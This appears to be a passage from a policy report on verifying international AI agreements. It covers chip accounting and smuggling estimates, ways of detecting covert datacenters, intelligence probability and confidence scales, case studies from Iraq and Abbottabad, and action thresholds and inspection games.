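Besides looking for buildings, an agency can estimate how many AI chips the factories have made and subtract those it can account for. The remainder is an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. For chips from TSMC, this requires the cooperation of manufacturers, sellers and their governments, but not of the suspected state. For chips that the suspected state makes itself, the agency would need access to its factories or good intelligence about them.

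Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They take that as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

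The unit labelled "chips" may be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. If the unit is H100-equivalents, the number of physical chips is different, but the shares are the same.

The number of missing chips doesn't show where they are. A million missing chips could be in one enormous cluster, in a hundred clusters of 10,000, or spread over thousands of small companies that no one has asked. Some will have broken, and others may be in storage. All of these would leave the same gap in the accounts, but only some would break an agreement.

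Accounting alone also could not rule out a hidden cluster of the sizes at issue. A cluster of 10,000 chips is 0.05 percent of the 20.2 million total, and a cluster of 100,000 is 0.5 percent. To show that nobody had the smaller one, investigators would have to get both the production total and the count of known chips right to within 10,000 chips.

Another problem with the limit of a million is that it relies on knowing who owns the chips, which doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI's list of datacenters covers only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million. The list includes only very large sites, so a broader effort would find more, but many chips with a known owner still have no known location. A state that wanted to cheat might be the registered owner of the chips it was hiding. To set a firm limit, an agreement would have to treat a chip as accounted for only when inspectors had found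 it at a declared site.

According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, in a disputed case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Purchase records would account for all 136,000, including those Nvidia did not catalogue. There may be an innocent explanation for the difference, and Epoch AI's calculations allow that none of the uncatalogued chips went to China.

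### The record of chip smuggling

American export controls offer a rare test of how well chips can be tracked when buyers want to evade tracking. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of the controls by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power.

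Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain. In indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, prosecutors and journalists alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, who are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, reaching an estimate of about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

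The other calculation starts with the sellers inside China, where trading these chips is not illegal. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by their estimated annual sales, roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each, and added an allowance for buyers who bought without a middleman. This gave about 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The final estimate combines the two results and gives more weight to the diversion evidence.

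The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators noticed between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips (a note to the study says 10 to 60), with a middle value of about 25 percent. It chose this range partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the range is an informed guess, not a measured rate. Estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar. However, ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method, so their agreement adds little evidence.

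Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but a Chinese company may be running them in a datacenter that everyone knows about, so the estimate does not show that China has covert datacenters. It does suggest that hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents can probably cross a border despite a ban, and that investigators may still disagree about the total by a factor of five. An agreement that tracked chips from the factory would have better records than export controls do, and China would be a party to it, but it would still begin with all the existing chips whose location is uncertain.

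### Human sources and whistleblowers

Insiders can report things that photographs can't show. Scher and colleagues write that anyone inside a large datacenter can immediately tell what the building is. Insiders may also know which chips it contains and what those chips compute, so they can supply evidence for every part of an accusation.

Innocent activity can mislead human sources. The electricians who wire a covert cluster do much the same work as those who wire an ordinary one, and they may not know whether the owner has declared it. Sources can also misremember, exaggerate or lie. None of the detection studies estimates how often a covert project would produce a whistleblower or how often a report would be false.

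Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective because such sources have a strong record in other fields and can check a wide range of claims. An agency can recruit a spy without the host government's consent, but formal interviews normally require it. Whistleblowers need a safe way to make contact, which a hostile government will try to deny them.

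Buying chips can create witnesses as well. One broker in Epoch AI's smuggling study arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company. That is far fewer chips than satellites can reliably find, but the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Smaller sites leave fewer traces of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten note that these sites employ fewer people and attract less public attention.

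Human sources may matter more in future. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that recruited sources will become more important because AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available but also produce a great deal of noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate. The article is about espionage in general, so it is not evidence that agencies would manage to recruit sources in the right datacenter.

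### Intercepted communications

An agency could use signals intelligence to look for patterns in a building's network traffic or to read messages between the people involved.

Koopmanschap and Barten are pessimistic about detecting a hidden datacenter from its network traffic. Chips exchange data in a distinctive pattern during training, but these exchanges stay on the site's internal network. External traffic is modest and intermittent, mainly downloads of data and software and occasional copies of the model, and it resembles the downloads and backups of many ordinary businesses. A state that wanted to hide the site could remove even this weak signal, so Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest datacenter that could be detected this way.

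Their argument applies less to messages. A purchase order, a complaint about a late delivery or an instruction to keep the site off the register could be strong evidence even if the cluster were small. Innocent customers also send purchase orders and complaints, so the agency would still have to connect the message to a building and check whether that building is on the register. The agency could intercept messages without the host's cooperation, although doing so may well be illegal under the host's laws.

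### Whether a large secret project could stay hidden

Scher and colleagues are optimistic about finding sites with 10,000 chips or more. Their case is strongest for the largest sites. A project with 100,000 chips needs a large power supply and cooling plant, has to get its chips from a few suppliers, and employs staff who might talk. The state would have to hide all of these signs, because an agency might need only one to start looking in the right place.

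Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they conclude that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state deliberately hides. A state can weaken each physical signal, and the gap in the chip accounts is large enough for several such sites. They also say that concealment has received too little study and that public information does not show what agencies could achieve by combining their methods. Their conclusion therefore mainly reflects how little anyone knows, and does not show that a state could succeed in hiding such a site.

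The two groups mostly disagree about sites of around 10,000. The more cautious view has better support here, because the public evidence concerns datacenters that nobody was trying to hide, and Clymer's results are too sparse to show how quickly detection would get worse if someone were. Scher and Thiergart, who also work at MIRI, were reluctant to depend on finding buildings and preferred to track chips through the supply chain, partly because covert datacenters may be hard to detect and partly because developers may learn to train one model across many sites.

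Tracking would at least keep the state from expanding its hidden stock of chips. If every new chip went to a monitored facility, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, agencies would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

Syria's reactor gives some support to both sides. Its disguise worked against satellites, but photographs from the ground exposed it. The building was identified as a reactor about two years after it was discovered. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, so an agency working at the same pace would identify the site long after the training run had finished.

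## Likelihood and confidence in an intelligence judgement

Intelligence agencies describe the uncertainty of a judgement on two scales. Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks a claim is. Analytic confidence is the quality of the sources and reasoning behind that judgement. A government that confuses the two may act on a plausible story from one doubtful source as if several reliable sources had confirmed it.

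### The likelihood scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the American rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive's likelihood scale has seven steps, with two interchangeable terms for each. The British scale, called the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

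| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
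| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The scales differ most in the middle. In the earlier illustration, the probability that a site was an undeclared cluster doing prohibited work was 41 percent. An American analyst would call that "unlikely" and a British one a "realistic possibility". Analysts from the two countries could therefore agree on the number and still give their governments different impressions.

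The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that this vagueness achieves nothing, because a reader who has to act on a range and knows nothing more can only treat it as its midpoint. They also complain that "remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. This matters in a search of a whole country, because the chance that any given building hides a cluster is tiny and the American scale has no term for one in 1,000.

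An intelligence practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief makes the opposite complaint, that the bands are too fine for forecasting human behaviour. The writer, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says very few used the official framework. If that is typical, a reader can't assume that "likely" in an American report means 55 to 80 percent.

### High, moderate and low confidence

Confidence is harder to define than likelihood. ODNI writes that it may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well analysts understand the topic. The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The UK government uses the same three levels and assigns them based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or volatile the subject is.

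The National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college, described the resulting confusion in a paper that covers information up to April 2019. Most American agencies had agreed on three levels of confidence but disagreed on the criteria for them. All of them gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Most reports seemed to use "moderate" by default.

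For a suspected datacenter, these criteria work roughly as follows. Confidence is high when several good sources with separate access agree and the reasoning needs few assumptions. It is moderate when the sources are credible but don't fully corroborate one another, or when the conclusion depends on an untested assumption. It is low when the evidence is fragmentary or the analysts seriously doubt a source.

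Analysts can judge a claim likely and still have low confidence in that judgement. For example, a report might read: "The warehouse probably holds an undeclared AI cluster. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one former employee, whom we have not interviewed." The analysts might put the likelihood at 65 percent, but that estimate could fall to 10 percent if they learned that the employee was lying.

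Analysts can also have high confidence in a judgement that something is only 50 percent likely. Suppose reliable shipping records show that AI chips went to five of ten identical warehouses, but not which five. Each warehouse has a 50 percent chance of holding chips, and analysts can be highly confident in that figure.

Some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense, however. The National Intelligence University gives the example of judging, with low confidence, that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow. Evidence that analysts barely trust can't justify near certainty. The university sees this as part of a deeper problem, which is that the factors that determine confidence also affect likelihood.

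ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep the two scales separate. A judgement that gives only a confidence level is also unclear. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises an American estimate for judging "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to make enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. A reader can't tell whether the analysts thought this 80 or 99 percent likely. The American officials who briefed reporters on Al Kibar also gave a confidence level for each conclusion but no likelihood.

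### Combining evidence about one site

Likelihood should change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Every number in the following example is invented. An agency has a list of 100,000 sites, of which 100, or one in 1,000, are covert datacenters. Its software examines satellite images and flags 90 percent of the covert sites and 1 percent of the others. That produces 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so the probability that a flagged site is covert is

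90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8 percent.

As in the earlier example of a classifier, most flags are false because innocent sites are so common.

The agency then obtains electricity records. Constant demand, day and night, is ten times more likely at a covert site than at an innocent one, appearing at 80 percent of covert sites and 8 percent of innocent ones. Of the flagged sites, 72 covert and about 80 innocent ones remain, so the probability that a remaining site is covert rises to 47 percent. A human source then names one of these sites. The source is five times more likely to name a site if it is covert (50 percent compared with 10 percent), which leaves 36 covert sites and 8 innocent ones and raises the probability to 82 percent.

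There is a shortcut. The number of times likelier that a piece of evidence is at a covert site is called its Bayes factor. The factors here are 90 for the imagery (90 percent divided by 1 percent), 10 for the power record and 5 for the source. The starting odds are 1 to 999, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by its factor:

(1/999) × 90 × 10 × 5 ≈ 4.5.

Odds of 4.5 to 1 are a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82 percent.

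This multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent among innocent sites and among covert sites. Innocent sites flagged in imagery, for example, must be no more likely than other innocent sites to use power constantly. This is doubtful, because a refrigerated warehouse has a large cooling plant, which might fool the software, and runs day and night. If many of the false flags are refrigerated warehouses, constant power use will be common among falsely flagged sites.

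Suppose that 40 percent of wrongly flagged sites use power constantly, compared with 8 percent of innocent sites in general. Among flagged sites, constant power use is then only twice as likely at a covert site as at an innocent one (80 percent against 40). The power record's factor falls from 10 to 2, and the same three pieces of evidence give a 47 percent probability that the site is covert.

| Evidence so far (all numbers invented) | Covert sites left | Innocent sites left, if independent | Probability covert | Innocent sites left, if imagery and power share a cause | Probability covert |
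|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Imagery flag | 90 | 999 | 8% | 999 | 8% |
| Flag and constant power use | 72 | 80 | 47% | 400 | 15% |
| Flag, power use and human source | 36 | 8 | 82% | 40 | 47% |

On the American scale, the likelihood that the site is covert drops from "very likely" to "roughly even chance", although the agency has the same evidence. Three sources, two of which share a cause, are worth no more here than two independent ones. The independence of sources therefore matters more than their number. In the extreme case, ten reports that repeat one person's account are worth no more than that account.

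The result also depends on the starting rate and the error rates. If one site in 100,000 were covert, the same three pieces of evidence would give only a 4 percent probability that a site was covert, even if they were fully independent. If the software wrongly flagged 3 percent of innocent sites instead of 1 percent, the 82 percent figure would fall to 60 percent. Since public studies provide few measured error rates for such detectors, an agency should not take the final figure too literally. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumption the conclusion depends on.

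Independence also matters when two agencies compare conclusions. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 percent chance that a state will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but someone who knew both facts would presumably give a higher estimate than either analyst. If the two facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84 percent. If both analysts had heard the same rumour, their agreement would add nothing. Governments comparing their conclusions about a suspected datacenter would therefore have to tell each other something about where their evidence came from.

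### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons ("high confidence") and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme ("moderate confidence"). After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

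The presidential WMD Commission investigated the intelligence failure on Iraq and published its report in 2005. Its *Case Study* goes through the evidence for each type of weapon.

The biological claim depended almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who said that Iraq made biological agents in mobile facilities. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, but would not give American agencies direct access to him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him, which together had the evidential value of a single source. The commission noted that daily reports on one subject can seem to confirm one another even when they all come from the same person.

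Analysts believed three other sources had each corroborated Curveball with one report. One of them took back his account in October 2003. American officials had judged another a fabricator in May 2002, but they never recalled his report. By July analysts were using it again, and it appeared in the October 2002 estimate and later in Colin Powell's speech to the UN. The commission also considered the third source problematic, but the public version of its study omits the details.

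The CIA finally got to question Curveball directly in March 2004. Satellite images of the main site he had described showed a wall that would have blocked the mobile units he said drove in and out, and he could not explain this. The agency concluded that he had made up his reports, perhaps to secure asylum.

The chemical claim relied mainly on satellite images of trucks at about 11 sites. Some of the trucks were of a type that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, and analysts thought they saw unusual security. From this they inferred that some trucks might be carrying chemical weapons, then that the many shipments meant large quantities, and then that Iraq had restarted production. Each step added uncertainty, as with the chain of propositions about a datacenter, but the agencies still gave the final judgement "high confidence". They also had reports from human sources, but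 rated none of them highly reliable and only six moderately reliable.

For the nuclear claim, most agencies relied on Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes, which could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove.

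The commission considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq. The country had used chemical weapons, and after the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had discovered that its nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought. But the commission criticised analysts for letting this hypothesis become a presumption. Analysts in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of further concealment. The first discovery of a hidden AI cluster could have a similar effect on later judgements about the same state.

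In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee had similarly found that most of the main judgements overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it, according to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004). It also found that the agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainties to policymakers (OnTheIssues). The committee said "group think" had led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive (CNN, 2004). The senators disagreed about whether analysts had been under pressure to reach certain conclusions, but the WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments.

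The estimate did contain caveats, including that its writers lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes, according to The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*. That admission is hard to reconcile with "high confidence". The National Intelligence University notes that the estimate did not explain its confidence terms. By agencies' current criteria, a single source whom they could not question directly should not have justified high confidence.

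One failure does not show how often high-confidence judgements are wrong, particularly since the inquiries examined this estimate because it turned out so badly. But they found mistakes that analysts could easily repeat when assessing a datacenter, such as counting one source several times and taking ordinary trucks or cooling units as signs of secret activity.

### The estimates on the bin Laden compound

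In spring 2011 American officials tried to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser use published accounts to describe a March meeting with President Obama. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95 percent, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60 percent. Most people seemed to put it at about 80 percent, and some put it as low as 40 or even 30 percent. Obama complained that he was hearing "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". By these accounts he concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

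Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president should have had a single number. They explain why with two urns of marbles, one 40 percent red and the other 80 percent red. Someone who draws a marble without knowing which urn is which has a 60 percent chance of getting a red one, the average of the two figures. If the higher figure seems twice as credible as the lower, the right answer is the weighted average, 67 percent. An estimate below these averages would give the low figure more weight than one believes it deserves.

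For Abbottabad, they average 40, 60, 80 and 95 and get 69 percent. This counts each figure once, although most of the people present seem to have been near 80. They would also give less weight to the lowest estimate, which was deliberately biased downwards because it came from a "Red Team", a group of analysts told to question the evidence. By this reasoning, Obama's 50/50 gave too much weight to the least credible figures.

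Kay disputes that account in *The Point Of Probabilities*. He takes Obama's complaint about disguised uncertainty as a sign that Obama had not settled on 50/50, and had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. If Kay is right, Obama did not make the error that Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute to him, but their argument about how advisers should combine estimates would still hold.

Averaging makes sense only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Otherwise it can give far too low a result, as in the example of the arms imports and the air force exercises. In the Abbottabad case, everyone may have seen the same evidence. Morell said the participants were all looking at the same things and differed because of their past experience. His own included the debate over Iraq's weapons, which had made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial information.

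Bin Laden was in the compound, but this doesn't prove that 95 percent was the best estimate. Events rated 95 percent likely should happen more often than events rated 40 percent likely, but both should sometimes happen. By Bayes' rule, this one outcome favours the 95 percent estimate over the 40 percent one by a factor of only about 2.4.

Leaders also need to know whether it is worth waiting for more evidence, which a single average can hide. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts express confidence as "responsiveness", or how much the estimate might move within a set period. Their invented examples all start at 70 percent. In one, the agency has no ways left to collect information, and at the end of the month the estimate is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80 percent. In another, there is a 35 percent chance of proof that bin Laden is there, a 15 percent chance of proof that he isn't,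 and a 50 percent chance that nothing changes. Waiting is far more useful in the second case.

Ordinary confidence levels don't convey this difference. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that by April 2011 analysts might have had only low or medium confidence but still have expected to learn little more. An agency could tell its government that there is a 60 percent chance that a suspected site is a datacenter, and that an aircraft due over it next week may settle the matter. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama should have received a clear likelihood, based on a weighted average, and a separate statement of confidence.

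Friedman and Zeckhauser's scheme has drawbacks. Someone has to decide whose estimate is more credible, which they admit is subjective and contentious. Analysts who know their figures will be averaged may also exaggerate to pull the average their way. But a leader who receives only the separate estimates has to weigh them too, usually knowing less about the evidence and the people who produced it.

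They also warn against lowering or raising a probability out of caution. An analyst who fears a false accusation might report 50 percent instead of 65, while one who fears missing a dangerous project might report 80. Either analyst would be making a decision that belongs to the government, and the government could not tell.

### Deception by the watched state

A state with a hidden datacenter has reason to manipulate the evidence. It might disguise the cooling plant or buy chips through front companies. It could also plant false evidence, perhaps to send inspectors to an empty warehouse and discredit its accuser. ODNI lists possible denial and deception among the factors analysts should consider when describing the quality of their sources.

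Sources that look independent may all be part of the same deception. An agency may treat satellite images, power records and a defector's account as separate checks, but a government could run chillers beside an empty hall, supply matching power records and send a false defector to tell the same story. Analysts can reduce this risk by looking for evidence that the government does not control, such as a foreign manufacturer's sales records.

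Analysts can also overestimate deception, as they did with Iraq. They may reason that a clever state would leave no trace, and so treat the lack of a trace as suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search finds nothing at 90 percent of well-hidden clusters and at 99 percent of innocent sites. If analysts put the probability of a hidden cluster at 20 percent before the search, finding nothing should lower it to about 18.5 percent. Because a state may be hiding a cluster well, an empty search should reassure analysts only slightly, but they shouldn't treat it as evidence of guilt.

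Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a rule for catching this mistake. Analysts' present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold in future. If finding a trace would increase their suspicion, then finding none must reduce it, at least slightly. Analysts whose suspicion would rise either way should already have a higher estimate.

Positive signs of concealment, such as the false roof on Syria's reactor, count as evidence. To judge how strong that evidence is, analysts should ask how often states disguise buildings that have nothing to do with the agreement. Many military sites have camouflage, and a state may want to hide a missile factory as much as a datacenter.

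### Structured methods and outside review

Agencies try to reduce such errors with structured methods, which require analysts to set out their reasoning in a fixed way. ODNI requires them to state important assumptions, assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would change their judgement. For a suspected datacenter, they could list a refrigerated warehouse and a cryptocurrency mine as alternatives and check which evidence each would also produce. This should show that the warehouse could explain both the imagery flag and the power record.

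There is little evidence that these methods make judgements more accurate. The UK government says that its standard process reduces subjectivity and that academic research informed the terms and ranges in its yardstick, but it cites no test of whether judgements with high ratings are right more often. The National Intelligence University found that, despite years of revised guidance, confidence levels had not been shown to give accurate insight into uncertainty. After studying nearly 400 declassified National Intelligence Estimates, Friedman and Zeckhauser argued that current methods can reduce accuracy, because analysts using them try to eliminate uncertainty that they should be assessing. These are criticisms of practice, not experiments, so they do not show that the methods are useless, but they suggest that an agency should not raise its confidence merely because its analysts followed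 the procedure.

The Iraq case offers some support for outside review. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might not be authentic, but the CIA kept answering questions about the deal for months without checking the documents. When the IAEA received copies, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

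But reviewers who share the same assumptions may repeat the same mistake. The WMD Commission noted that other major intelligence services also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A good objection also doesn't help if managers ignore it. Officers in the CIA's own operations branch doubted Curveball, but the agency's leaders gave more weight to the confidence of its analysts and of the foreign intelligence service that had interviewed him. Reviewers ordered to disagree may also argue against a correct judgement. In the Abbottabad case, the Red Team's estimate was the furthest from the truth, although its questions may still have been useful.

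The forged documents suggest that an outside body is most useful when it can examine the original evidence. An inspectorate told only that "the state bought 5,000 chips" could do little to check the claim, but if it had the invoice, it could check the serial numbers with the manufacturer. Agencies will often resist sharing originals because doing so could expose a source, so an inspectorate may have the most trouble getting the evidence that most needs checking.

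A government can also test its analysts on cases where the answer is known. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider existing systems for evaluating analysts underdeveloped, partly because analysts rarely state probabilities in a form that can be scored. An agency could give its analysts evidence about a mix of declared datacenters and ordinary buildings, and ask for the percentage chance that each is a datacenter. About 80 percent of the sites they rate 80 percent likely to be datacenters should turn out to be datacenters. This test would reveal habitual overconfidence, but it would not show how well the analysts would perform against a state trying to deceive them.

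## How sure a state should be before it acts

A government can reasonably ask another state about a suspicious warehouse after one doubtful report, but bombing the warehouse on the same evidence would be reckless. Each response has its own action threshold, which is the probability of a violation above which that response is worth its risks. An agency that calls a detection "confident" therefore also has to say which response the evidence justifies.

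### Deriving the threshold

Suppose analysts put the probability of a violation at *p*. Let *C* be the cost of acting if the state turns out to be innocent, such as a diplomatic quarrel or, at worst, a war. Let *B* be the loss that acting avoids if the violation is real, minus whatever the response itself costs in that case. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile if

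*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the government should act when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The table applies this rule to four responses. All the values are invented for illustration, and *B* is 20 throughout. The last column assumes that the analysts' probabilities are accurate.

| Response | Cost if the state is innocent (*C*) | Action threshold | Share of targets that are innocent when *p* is exactly at the threshold |
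|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| Request for an inspection | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Public accusation | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Sabotage | 180 | 90% | 10% |

In the earlier illustration, analysts thought it 68 percent likely that a site was an undeclared cluster and 41 percent likely that the cluster was also doing prohibited work. With the costs in this table, their government could publicly accuse the host of keeping an undeclared cluster. It could also request an inspection to look for prohibited training, but should not yet allege it publicly.

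The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*, so higher stakes don't change it if both grow in proportion. If only one grows, the threshold can change a lot. Someone who thinks an illegal training run could kill everyone might put *B* at 1,620 instead of 20, which would lower the threshold for sabotage from 90 percent to 10 percent. Someone who thinks sabotage could start a nuclear war would raise *C* as well, and might end up back at 90 percent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either number, so the formula can't settle this disagreement. Two governments can read the same intelligence, agree on *p*, and still disagree about what to do.

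The table keeps *B* the same for every response, which is simple but unrealistic. If a private query prevented as much harm as sabotage, no government would need sabotage. A harsher response makes sense only if it achieves more, and the government should compare it with the next best option, not with doing nothing. Suppose an inspection request avoids a loss of 10 and sabotage a loss of 20, and the harm from acting against an innocent state is the same as before. Choosing sabotage over the request then gains an extra 10 if the suspected state is guilty and does an extra 175 of harm if it is innocent. The government should therefore be at least about 95 percent sure of guilt (175/185) before it chooses sabotage over the request.

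### Delay and reputation

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait for better evidence. Suppose it is considering a public accusation and *p* is 60 percent. With the table's numbers, accusing now is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4. If evidence from an aircraft will settle the matter next week, the government could wait and accuse only if the accusation is true. Even if the delay reduces the benefit from 20 to 15, waiting is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9, more than twice as much.

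Waiting is no longer the better choice if the delay would lose more than two-thirds of the benefit, which could easily happen if a training run finished during the week. Low analytic confidence is another reason to wait, if there is time and better evidence is coming.

A government that expects to make many accusations also has to think about its reputation. A false accusation makes the next one less believable, and ignoring good evidence may encourage other states to cheat. Both effects belong in *C* and *B*, but officials dealing with one urgent case can easily overlook them.

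### A Chinese ship without the alleged cargo

In the summer of 1993, the United States alleged that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for the Gulf, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied this. After weeks of dispute, Chinese and Saudi officials searched the ship at the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals. The United States said it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, and it declined to apologise.

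The accusation may still have been reasonable at the time, since one in five accusations made at 80 percent probability should be false. But the ship's owner and customers bore the delay, so part of *C* can fall on people other than the accuser. The case also gave China a precedent to cite whenever Washington says that several sources agree.

The dispute ended because the accusation named a ship and its cargo, and searchers could open the containers. A comparable accusation about chips would have to name a building, and the host would have to let inspectors in. Even then, a search that found nothing might not clear the host, because the host could have moved the chips first. A ship that stays at sea has fewer chances to unload unobserved. A false accusation about a datacenter could therefore take longer to disprove than this one did, which is a reason for a state to set a higher threshold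 before accusing another publicly.

### Cheats who anticipate the inspector

The rule also assumes that *p* doesn't depend on the threshold, just as the chance of rain wouldn't. But a state deciding whether to cheat can take the other side's threshold into account. If it knows that nobody requests an inspection below 20 percent, it can try to keep suspicion just below that.

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one side chooses whether to cheat and the other whether to inspect, and each tries to anticipate the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if an inspection catches it, and that inspections always catch cheats. If inspectors come with probability *q*, cheating pays when

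10(1 − *q*) > 30*q*,

which means when *q* is below 25 percent. If inspectors came more often than that, the state would comply, and they would be wasting their effort. If they came less often, it would cheat, and they should come more often. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. Inspectors come 25 percent of the time, and the state cheats just often enough to leave them undecided about coming. That rate of cheating is the inspectors' own action threshold, or 20 percent with the costs in the table.

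Heavier penalties therefore allow fewer inspections but don't reduce cheating, because the cheating rate depends on what the inspectors stand to lose. The rate does fall if inspectors lose less by inspecting an innocent state. If *C* for an inspection fell from 5 to 1, the cheating rate would fall from 20 percent to 5 percent.

Inspectors can do better still if they commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 25 percent of the time, whatever they suspect, because cheating would then never be worthwhile. They would have to carry out even inspections that looked pointless, which governments may find hard to justify to the people who fund them. If each inspection caught only half of all violations, the inspection rate would have to double, and if it caught fewer than a quarter, even constant inspection would not deter this state.

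Real governments don't know each other's gains and losses this precisely. Still, *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the U.S. Senate's report on the 2010 New START treaty, used similar reasoning about Russia. The treaty allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and inspectors at a missile base could check how many warheads one missile carried. The senators thought Russia was unlikely to break a major limit unless it expected a low chance of being caught. On that view, a few years of clean inspections would be fairly good evidence of compliance, even though inspectors had looked at only a few missiles.

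### Effective verification

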